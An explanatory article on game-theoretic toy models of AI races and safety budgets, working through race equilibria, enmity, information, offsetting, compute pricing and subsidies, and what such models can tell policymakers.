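# Toy economic models of AI safety allocation: what they can and cannot tell practitioners

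## What it means to treat AI safety as an allocation problem

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, also employ people to make those systems safer, for instance by testing whether a model deceives its developers or by keeping it under human control as its abilities grow. Development and safety work draw on the same money, specialists and computers. Some economists and AI governance researchers therefore study safety as an allocation problem, in which a limited resource must be divided between competing uses. They often use toy models, which are mathematical models deliberately simplified to show how a mechanism works. In a typical toy model, a few labs race for a prize and each chooses how much effort to put into speed and how much into safety. Researchers then calculate the overall risk that results from the labs' separate choices.

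Treating safety as an allocation problem assumes that safety increases more or less smoothly with resources, so it ignores the possibility that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe at any level of spending. But this framing lets us ask why a lab whose managers fear a disaster might still spend too little on preventing one.

### What labs divide, and who decides

Money is the most familiar resource. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing for customers and $2.9 billion on staff. Staff are also a scarce resource, since a researcher who studies how to control a model could usually have worked on improving it instead.

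Computing power, or compute, is the resource that recent models treat most explicitly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes three uses: serving customers, developing stronger models, and making models safer. A chip used for one is unavailable for the others, and labs cannot quickly buy more because they commit to most of their chips years ahead. For a lab at full speed, Gan assumes that 50 percent of compute goes into making AI more capable sooner (the research share), 5 percent into lowering the risk of disaster (the safety share), and the remaining 45 percent into serving customers.

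Anthropic has published limited evidence to compare with that assumption. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that the public should be able to see how labs allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of the company's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety's share was about 6 percent for one week in July. That is a share of research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. Gan's 5 percent is a share of total compute and comes to about 9 percent on the same basis as Anthropic's figure, so anyone comparing safety shares has to check the denominator first.

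Time is the least tangible resource. A lab that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for safety work before it takes the next step. Pacing means advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). In the *Cooperating against Catastrophe* model (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), labs decide only when to race and when to pause.

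A lab can gain time by giving research less compute, though not in proportion to the cut. In Gan's baseline, AI goes from automating the work of programmers to outperforming top experts in 18 months. Halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of that period by only about four months, because Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, and because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

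The decision-maker may be a lab's management, a government or, in the most abstract models, a whole society. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. As far as Gan's account shows, neither figure came from the kind of model described here.

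### The vocabulary

When the front rows of a football crowd stand up, everyone behind them stands too, and soon nobody can see better than when all were seated. Nobody gains by sitting down alone. Economists would call the spectators players and describe how good the afternoon is for each of them as a payoff, a number that ranks outcomes from one player's point of view. The standing crowd is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice, but an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

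The crowd gets stuck because each person who stands blocks somebody else's view but does not bear that harm. Such a harm to others is an externality. Haste in an AI race is usually blamed on the hazard externality, the part of the risk from one lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates it from two other possible reasons for haste, impatience and the wish to beat a rival to the prize.

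To judge how bad an equilibrium is, economists compare it with what a planner, an imagined single decision-maker, would choose for everyone. A planner would have everyone in the crowd sit down. The planner is only a benchmark, and the comparison does not assume that a government could fill that role.

Hazard here means the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 2 percent a month gives a total risk of about 30 percent over 18 months, rather than 36 percent, because each month's 2 percent applies only if the earlier months passed without a catastrophe. Whether slowing down reduces the total depends on the source of the risk. Some may build up with each month that people run a dangerous system, and some with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slowing down increases the first and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety researchers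 use the extra time to reduce both. Models that don't include time leave out these distinctions and use a single probability of catastrophe.

### A minimal race

The following model is an illustration with as few parts as possible, and does not come from any of the published papers. The most similar published model is in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where firms also divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

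In the model, N identical labs each have one unit of resources and put x of it into speed and 1 − x into safety. Under the model's contest rule, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total speed, so a lab that puts 0.4 into speed against a single rival's 0.2 has a two-in-three chance of winning. If a lab wins, its AI is safe with probability 1 − x. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss or a disaster is worth 0.

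Write Y for the combined speed of all the other labs. One lab's payoff is then its chance of winning times its chance of being safe:

x/(x + Y) × (1 − x)

A little more speed raises the first factor and lowers the second. The lab does best where the two effects cancel in proportional terms. Per unit of extra speed the chance of winning grows by the proportion 1/x − 1/(x + Y), while the chance of being safe shrinks by the proportion 1/(1 − x). The best choice therefore satisfies

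1/x − 1/(x + Y) = 1/(1 − x)

Since the labs are identical, they all choose the same x in equilibrium, and total speed x + Y becomes Nx. The left side is then (N − 1)/(Nx). Cross-multiplying gives (N − 1)(1 − x) = Nx, and solving for x gives

x = (N − 1)/(2N − 1)

Whichever lab wins has spent this x on speed, so the chance of a safe outcome is 1 − x, or N/(2N − 1).

| Number of labs | Share spent on speed | Chance of a safe outcome |
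|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| 10 | 9/19 | 10/19 |
| Very many | close to 1/2 | close to 1/2 |

A lone lab would put almost nothing into speed, since any speed at all wins a race without rivals. Adding a second lab lowers the chance of safety from almost 1 to two thirds, and all further labs together lower it only to one half. It falls no further because a lab collects the prize only if its own AI is safe, so a lab that put everything into speed would earn nothing, however many rivals it had.

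Two labs that both start slow, at x = 0.1, have a reason to speed up. At that speed, each has an even chance of winning and a 90 percent chance of being safe if it wins, for a payoff of 0.45. But either lab can raise its payoff to 0.54 by moving to about 0.23 while its rival stays at 0.1. The rival's best response is then about 0.30, and further rounds of responses bring both labs to one third, where each has a payoff of 0.33. Both labs were better off at 0.1, but neither can restore that outcome by slowing down alone.

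One harsh assumption hides in the payoffs. Losing pays the same as a disaster, so a lab regards a rival's safe success as no better than catastrophe. The literature's word for this attitude is enmity: how much worse it is for a competitor if a rival wins safely than if it wins itself. Suppose now that there are two labs and that a rival's safe win is worth b, somewhere between 0 and 1, so that enmity is 1 − b. With y for the rival's speed, a lab's payoff becomes

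[x(1 − x) + b·y(1 − y)]/(x + y)

The same reasoning applies. Setting the slope of this expression to zero and then putting y = x leaves 2(1 − 2x) = (1 + b)(1 − x), which gives

x = (1 − b)/(3 − b)

At b = 0, x is one third, as before. At b = 0.5, the labs spend one fifth on speed, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 67 to 80 percent with no change in safety technology. At b = 1, a lab doesn't care who wins as long as the winner is safe, and x falls to 0.

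A planner who wants a safe outcome and does not mind which lab delivers it would also go as slowly as possible. This result is somewhat suspect because nothing in the model makes delay harmful. The model leaves out time, so the prize does not shrink with waiting, no patients go without new medicines, and no competitor outside the agreement catches up. The gap between the labs' one third and the planner's zero comes partly from rivalry and partly from this omission, so it does not measure how much too fast real labs are going.

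### Four things a toy model may deliver

The most modest use of a toy model is to show that something is possible, which requires no data. In the minimal model, two labs run a one-in-three risk of disaster even though each knows the odds exactly and loses everything it could have won if its own AI fails. So the argument that self-interest will keep the race safe, because no company would gamble on a technology whose failure would ruin it, needs some further premise.

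A model may also give the direction of an effect. In this model, risk rises with the number of labs and with the enmity between them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that splitting an industry into more firms raises the risk. But the direction of an effect can depend on the circumstances. In their model, giving every firm more resources changes the risk one way when there are few firms and the opposite way when there are many. A practitioner who wants to rely on a direction needs to know under what conditions it holds.

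The sizes of the effects are much more fragile. The 67 percent figure comes from two formulas, one for winning and one for safety, whose shapes were chosen for convenience. To get more meaningful sizes, researchers calibrate a model by choosing its numbers so that it reproduces a few target figures, but those targets may themselves be guesses. Gan takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from another group's worked example, and says explicitly that the results are implications of that example's judgments, not estimates.

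A forecast also needs measured inputs, assumptions that describe the actual labs, and ideally a record of earlier forecasts that came true. The minimal model has none of these. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) note that economists can use models for qualitative rather than quantitative predictions, and a toy model of an AI race should probably be used for nothing more precise.

### How a false model can be informative

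Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how people can learn from a model they know to be false. *Economic Models* (Gibbard and Varian, 1978) defines a model as "a story with a specified structure." It distinguishes using a model as an approximation, which distorts reality as little as the mathematics allows, from using it as a caricature, which deliberately exaggerates one feature to make its effect stand out. For Gibbard and Varian, a caricature is trustworthy when its conclusion is robust, meaning that a different caricature of the same feature leads to the same conclusion. The minimal race is plainly a caricature, so failing this test would undermine it, but the complaint that real labs are more complicated does not.

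In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) doubts that this is enough, because someone who compares models only with other models never leaves the world of models. In one of his examples, Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind. Sharp segregation emerged even when each coin needed only a third of its neighbours to match. Schelling concluded only that "certain mechanisms could work". Sugden thinks readers are right to conclude more, and compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but could have. Going from the model to the world takes an inductive leap, which is safer when the model's assumptions fit together and agree with what people know about how causes work.

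By that standard, the minimal race is credible in places. Labs do compete, and resources spent on one thing are unavailable for others. It is less credible that a lab's managers know their own probability of disaster, or that safety work never improves a product. Schelling could also point to segregated cities that showed the same effect as his model, whereas no one has observed an AI catastrophe of the kind these models describe. Observation can show whether labs speed up when a rival gains on them, but the link from speed to catastrophe has to be supported in other ways.

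Other writers leave more of the work to the reader. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2011), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, treat a model as something like a case, which people apply to a new problem by judging how similar the two are. Aydinonat, in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, objects that this neglects the role of idealised assumptions, and proposes treating models as arguments. That may be the most practical advice for someone setting a safety budget, because they can dispute an argument's premises one at a time. For example, the first version of the minimal race assumes that labs regard a rival's safe success as equal to a catastrophe. A reader who doesn't believe this has no reason to accept the model's figure of 67 percent.

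## The first formal AI race: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In the minimal race, a lab that is slightly faster than its rival is only slightly more likely to win, but in the first formal model of an AI race, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented this model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Their best-known result is that a race can become more dangerous when the competitors know more about their own and each other's abilities. Other researchers have since changed the model's assumptions and reached some different conclusions.

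### How the race works

Each of n labs has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each lab then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the other labs chose.

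As in the minimal race, a lab receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

In all versions of the model, raising µ lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. A lab that goes from total safety to none gains exactly one point of score. If µ is 0.2, talent and resources can separate two labs by at most 0.2 points, so recklessness decides the race. If µ is 5, capability usually decides it, and cutting corners adds little. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, though funders could favour lines of research where risk-taking brings little advantage.

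As in the minimal race, safety slows a lab down and never improves its product. The labs also choose their safety levels only once, so no lab can offer to slow down on condition that its rivals do the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real labs might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others, but the model does not include these steps.

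### Three states of knowledge

Suppose first that no lab knows any capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since researchers may know their resources well without knowing how hard the problem is. All labs then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one lab lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut gains the lab ε × es/µ. It also costs ε/n, because the lab's AI is now less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance at

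s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, labs choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With private knowledge, each lab knows its own capability x but nobody else's. A weak lab seldom wins, so it gives up little by making its AI less safe, and it cuts more. The same balancing of gain and loss gives

s = x/(en − e + 1)

with a ceiling of 1. The most capable lab always wins, and the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak. Write T for en − e + 1. The average risk is then 1 − µn/[(n + 1)T] for µ below T, and Tⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] for µ above it.

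With public knowledge, everyone knows everything, and only the top two labs matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must set its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore stops being worthwhile once es is no larger than Δ, and the leader chooses the highest safety that keeps the runner-up from trying:

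s = Δ/e

again with a ceiling of 1. If enmity is at its maximum and the leader is 0.1 ahead, the leader's AI has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. The average gap between the top two labs is µ/(n + 1), so the average risk is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is no more than e. For larger µ, the ceiling on safety adds (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

Armstrong and colleagues plot these risks as curves for two and five labs. At µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

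| Enmity | Labs | No knowledge | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### When more labs and more enmity raise the risk

Going from two labs to five raises the risk everywhere in the table, but not for every µ. When labs know nothing, the risk stays at zero until the number of labs exceeds µ/e. Under public knowledge, an extra lab always adds risk because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. Under private knowledge, the effect reverses when capability matters enough. At enmity 0.5, the risks with two and five labs are equal near µ = 3.8, and at µ = 5 the risk is 3.0 percent with two labs but 1.3 percent with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak labs take risks in this case, and the most capable of five labs is rarely weak.

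Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas in this model each new lab brings its own capability. The two models are both very simplified, but they differ and still agree, which is some reason to trust the direction of the result, at least where labs can see each other's progress.

Enmity raises the risk, except where ignorant labs are already choosing total safety, in which case it has no effect. But some risk can remain even as enmity approaches zero. With private knowledge, two labs and µ = 1, the risk falls only to about one in three. A lab that hardly minds losing still prefers to win, because any rival it would beat is weaker and would take even less care.

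Policy could change enmity more easily than it could change µ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to the model a promise by all labs that the winner will donate part of the prize to good causes. If labs pledge half the prize and value donated money as much as money they keep, effective enmity halves. For two labs with public knowledge, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk in the table from 67 to 42 percent. This assumes that labs trust the winner to pay, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

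### Why knowledge can hurt

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either kind of knowledge in this model. An ignorant lab has to assume that it has an average chance of winning, so it has something to lose by making its AI less safe. A lab that knows it is behind loses this reason for caution. At maximal enmity and with public knowledge, the runner-up abandons safety altogether, and the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. At µ = 1, the average lead between two labs is only one third, so the risk is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent under complete ignorance.

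Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on µ and the level of enmity. At maximal enmity, the two are equally dangerous up to µ = 1, and public knowledge is more dangerous beyond that. With two labs and enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer until µ reaches about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases as labs know more about each other and themselves, but their formulas don't support so general a claim. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they suggest encouraging labs to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to guard it otherwise. They also warn that secrecy can damage trust.

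When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in *AI & Society* in 2016, they added to the abstract that the results would be useful if they "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

### Letting luck into the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected to the rule that the highest score always wins. They kept the random capabilities and the subtraction of safety from capability, but made the players two states racing for a military technology, and let the weaker performer win sometimes. In their contest, a state with a lead of L points wins with probability

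1/(1 + exp(−mL))

Here m is the contest sensitivity, which they call decisiveness. It measures how strongly a small lead raises the odds of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at m = 5, 73 percent at m = 10 and near certainty at m = 100. The 2013 model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

Luck generally makes the race safer. When m is close to zero, cutting corners hardly affects who wins, and both states choose total safety. Risk rises with m, although for public knowledge Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that it is higher at the top end of the scale than at the bottom. Two of the earlier conclusions hold at every m: ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, and more enmity never makes states more careful.

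The ranking of private and public knowledge no longer always holds. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. Public knowledge is dangerous when two states are nearly level, because each sees that a tiny cut in safety could decide the race. Luck makes that cut less valuable, so level states quickly become more careful. A weak state that knows only its own capability adjusts more slowly. It keeps taking risks because it cannot tell whether its rival is just ahead or out of reach.

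Anyone deciding whether labs should disclose their capabilities would therefore want to know m, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is low early in a technology's development, when progress is hard to predict, and higher near the end. If so, openness helps at first and may later do harm. They illustrate the benefits of openness with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States believed it was far behind and built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a state can race because of a false belief about its rival, but building missiles quickly is weak evidence about cutting corners on safety.

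Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing lab may have built and tested dangerous systems too, so they let overall safety depend on a weighted average of both sides' choices. This raises the risk in all three knowledge settings. With no knowledge, no luck, maximal enmity and µ = 1, their formula gives a 50 percent risk if only the winner's safety counts and 75 percent if both sides' safety counts equally. Each side still bears the full loss of performance from its own precautions, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival if the rival wins. The loser also tends to be the weaker side, which usually takes less care. The 2013 model therefore understated the risk by counting only the winner's safety. Other modellers make the opposite choice. In the evolutionary race of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the player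 who behaves unsafely.

### Letting the racers wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states choose repeatedly instead of once and for all. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it may move up a level by chance. It can wait, or it can deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A given version is safer when the state deploying it knows more than the version requires, and at level 3 a state can deploy without any risk. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses and 0 if it wins.

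More enmity again never lowers the risk. But a close race is not always more dangerous, as it was in the 2013 model with public knowledge. A state one level behind may expect to lose unless it immediately deploys its crude technology at high risk. Stafford and colleagues call such a state a frustrated laggard. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who lagged also chose the unsafe option more often.

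Whether the gap or the tie is worse depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the crude technology settles the race. When this product is high, the gap is more dangerous. In a middle range, the tie is more dangerous because the laggard holds back until it has caught up. When the product is at most twice the risk of a cautious deployment, neither state deploys before it has mastered the technology, so there is no risk. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern only for some values of the other parameters, though their numerical calculations suggest it holds more widely. They also advise against concluding that outsiders should help a laggard catch up, since reducing enmity may work better.

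Easing the tradeoff between safety and performance can make disaster more likely. If safety researchers make the most powerful version of the technology less dangerous, states that had been holding back may decide to use it. This is offsetting, in which competitors respond to better safety methods by going faster and cancel part of the gain, except that here the added danger can exceed the gain. In one example with enmity of 0.3, the leader and the laggard both wait if deploying at the limit of their knowledge carries a risk above about 20 percent. Below about 17 percent, both deploy at once. With the other numbers in that example, reducing that risk from 21 to 16 percent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Further improvements do reduce the chance of disaster, because the states are already deploying everything they have.

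These are best cases, because Stafford and colleagues consider the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several. The lesson for safety researchers is fairly narrow. An improvement can backfire when it is just large enough to persuade someone to deploy. This is less likely when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have deployed anyway.

Letting labs move more than once also changes the value of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, labs can respond to each other's pace, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Labs in the 2013 model move only once, so they have no ongoing restraint for hidden capabilities to weaken.

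The three race models described here all assume a single winner and a prize that ends the race. That may suit a technology that gives its first owner a lasting military advantage, but it suits commercial AI less well, since several labs sell similar products and a lab that comes second can still earn a great deal. Contributors to Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, and that rivals copy new knowledge so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up too. If so, being first may be worth less, and waiting more, than these models assume. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may even delay too long, each hoping to learn from a rival's deployment.

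## Splitting one budget between safety and performance

In the 2013 race model and its successors, a lab that takes precautions loses performance directly. In other models, a lab divides a budget of money or compute between safety and performance. Researchers can use these models to study what happens when safety research succeeds, when compute becomes more expensive, or when more labs share the same resources. Each answer depends on a condition, so a regulator who wants to use it needs a way to check whether that condition holds.

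### When a safety breakthrough changes little

Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act as their developers intend, and explain it to every lab and government. Several years later, the systems labs deploy are still just as risky. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring AI competition, uses this story to introduce the safety-performance tradeoff model. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe described the model in a 2022 working paper.

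At the centre of the model is a curve showing the highest performance a lab can reach at each level of safety. Each lab picks a point on the curve. More performance improves its chance of beating its rivals but also makes a disaster more likely. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build the same kind of tradeoff from two production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into outputs. A lab that puts an amount of compute P into performance and S into safety gets

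performance: p = B × Pᵝ

safety: s = A × Sᵅ / pᶿ

Here s is the odds of avoiding disaster, so s = 3 means odds of three to one, or a 75 percent chance of avoiding it. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while α and β measure how strongly each responds to more compute. The parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

A safety breakthrough raises A. In an example with invented numbers, two labs have one unit of compute each, α and β are 0.5, and θ and B are 1. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and it loses its prize if it does. At A = 3, each lab spends half its compute on safety and the risk is 25 percent. If A doubled and the labs changed nothing, the risk would fall to 14 percent. But both labs respond by cutting their safety share to 36 percent, so the risk falls only to 18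 percent, and offsetting cancels about a third of the gain.

Offsetting is complete in the minimal race, where the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability x, the share of its resources that it spent on speed. Let a breakthrough multiply that risk by c, so that c = 0.5 halves the danger at every speed. With two labs, the equilibrium condition becomes

1/(2x) = c/(1 − cx)

which gives cx = 1/3. But cx is the risk itself, so the risk stays at one third whatever the value of c. If the danger at each speed halves, both labs double their speed. Neither gains from this, because their chances of winning depend only on the ratio of their speeds.

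This offsetting ends when labs cannot go any faster. In the minimal race, that happens once c falls to one third and both labs put everything into speed. Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit the performance boundary, and plots an example from the web app in which safety insights do not raise total safety until the cost of alignment has fallen far enough for labs to reach the boundary.

Risk can also rise if a lab's chance of winning depends on the size of its lead, as in the contest of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, rather than on the ratio of speeds. The risk in the minimal race is then 1 − 2c/m, where m is the contest sensitivity, until labs reach the boundary. The table uses m = 3, which gives the same starting risk.

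| Danger at any given speed, compared with before | Risk if the ratio of speeds decides | Risk if the size of the lead decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Once both labs are fast, extra speed matters less if the winner depends on the ratio of their speeds, but just as much as before if it depends on the size of the lead. In the second case, the labs keep accelerating because the breakthrough has made extra speed less dangerous without making it less useful for winning. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. It requires a particular contest rule and a safety method that works at every level of performance, and many real methods probably stop working at some level.

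A regulator therefore needs to know whether labs are holding back performance for the sake of safety. If a lab releases a stronger model as soon as a new safeguard makes it acceptable, it was not at the boundary, and some offsetting is likely. If it was already releasing the strongest model it could build, very little of the safeguard's benefit will be offset. As Modeling Cooperation points out, this implies that small safety improvements may help most where labs care least about safety. Even then, safety research may produce technology that moves the boundary outwards, and labs will use some of the extra room to increase performance.

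A regulator could observe some of this behaviour, and measurements of how much a safety method reduces performance would also help. Estimating the size of the effect requires a calibrated model, such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The tradeoff may also misdescribe some decisions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that how much a measure reduces usefulness may be less than half of what determines its political feasibility. Redwood's researchers expect capability research to enlarge the safety budget of reasonable developers in a hurry, which is the opposite of offsetting.

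### When dearer compute makes labs safer

Jensen and colleagues use their production functions to study the price of compute, which governments can influence more directly. Labs in their model buy as much compute as they like. A lab's chance of winning is again its share of total performance. A lab gets 1 for winning safely and 0 for losing, and every lab loses d in a disaster. The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues wrote a program that adjusts each lab's choices in response to the others' until no lab can do better by changing. They checked their results for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

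If the labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β

Suppose a lab doubles the compute it spends on both safety and performance. The added performance lowers the odds of safety and the added safety work raises them, and together they multiply the odds by 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at four to one, the initial chance of safety is 80 percent. Doubling both amounts lowers that chance to 74 percent if θ is 2, but raises it to 83 percent if θ is 0.5. When θ is 2, the lab becomes more dangerous as it grows, so a price rise that shrinks it makes it safer.

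In their abstract, Jensen and colleagues state the condition more loosely, as performance scaling faster than safety. This wording can mislead. Suppose that α is 0.3, β is 0.6 and θ is 0.2. Doubling both amounts of compute raises performance by 52 percent and the odds of safety by only 13 percent, so performance scales faster. But cheaper compute still makes these labs safer, because θ is below α/β. The outcome depends on whether extra performance creates safety problems faster than extra safety compute solves them. Jensen and colleagues also reverse the condition in their introduction, so a hurried reader could draw the opposite policy conclusion.

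It is unclear whether a regulator could tell if θ exceeds α/β. Many experiments have shown how performance grows with compute, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on safety, and cite results from a few safety benchmarks. Those results are evidence about α, but much weaker evidence about θ, which concerns how hard it will be to make future systems safe.

Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, contains a more usable version of the test. If safety research needs a growing share of compute as capabilities advance, making compute more expensive is likely to improve safety. A regulator could ask labs how much safety compute they needed to hold some measured risk constant from one generation of models to the next. The amount labs actually used would not show whether the needed share is growing, because competition can push the safety share down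 while the need for safety work goes up.

### Helping one lab

A government could also subsidise compute for one lab. A large enough subsidy brings the risk in this model as close to zero as the government likes, because the other labs can hardly compete and the favoured lab can spend freely on safety. Jensen and colleagues note that this result depends on the prize having a fixed size. A lab that valued better AI for its own sake would spend part of the subsidy on performance even without rivals.

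A smaller subsidy can do harm by putting one lab only slightly ahead. Jensen points out that safety can be especially low in this situation, since the lagging lab may try to catch up by trading safety for performance.

Suppose a government can halve the price of compute for one of two labs, and one lab is twice as productive as the other at raising performance. If θ is high, helping the stronger lab is safer than helping the weaker one, because a bigger lead eases the competitive pressure on the leader. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues plot, however, giving no subsidy is safest. If θ is low and either lab can cause a disaster, helping the weaker lab is better. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger lab is better whenever θ is above −1. A value below −1 would mean that safety gets much easier as performance improves.

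Whether to subsidise the more cautious lab depends on why it is cautious. If it believes that safety is harder to achieve, Jensen and colleagues find that helping it is better when its rival is complacent enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the rival is only somewhat complacent, helping the rival may be safer. If the cautious lab would instead suffer more from a disaster, subsidising its less worried competitor is safer for many values of the model's other parameters. A reckless lab that falls behind gives up much more safety to catch up than a worried one does, so it may do less damage when it is ahead.

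A regulator would have trouble applying these results because it can't tell from executives' public warnings whether they think safety is difficult or simply have more to lose from failure, and the two cases can call for opposite subsidies. Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising and that a discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably be much better. The 2023 paper does not model such a discount. The discount would reward safety directly, so the regulator would no longer need to know θ, but it would need an audit that only safe labs could pass.

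### One pool, more labs

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They keep the industry's total resources fixed and vary the number of firms sharing them. As Gan notes, each firm chooses only once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

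The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from AGI. When there are more firms than this, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk at arrival depends on which side of the same critical number the number of firms falls.

A small extension of the minimal race, simpler than their model, reproduces this pattern. Give each of N labs resources R, and let AGI arrive from each lab at the rate Rx per year, where x is again the share spent on speed and also the chance that this lab's AGI causes a disaster. A safe win pays 1, a rival's safe win pays 0, and a disaster costs every lab d. Labs prefer rewards sooner, so they discount the future at a rate ρ. In equilibrium

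[1 − 2(1 + d)x] × (ρ + NRx) = Rx × (1 − x − dNx)

The last bracket has the same sign as AGI's expected value to a lab that doesn't yet know who will win. When that value is zero, R drops out of the equation, and the number of labs is N = 2 + 1/d. The table uses d = 1, which means a disaster is as bad as winning is good, so the critical number of labs is three.

| Number of labs | Risk if resources are very scarce | Risk if resources are very plentiful | AGI's expected value to each lab, if resources are plentiful |
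|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 25% | 31% | −0.24 |

With two labs, each rushes partly out of impatience for the prize. When resources are plentiful, AGI arrives soon anyway, so impatience matters less and the labs can put more of their budget into safety. With five labs, each expects AGI to leave it worse off, so it welcomes any delay. Plentiful resources remove that delay, leaving only the wish to win before another lab does.

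None of the five labs gains by dropping out. A lab that left would have no chance of the prize but would still face a 27 percent risk of disaster from the other four, for an expected value of −0.27. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

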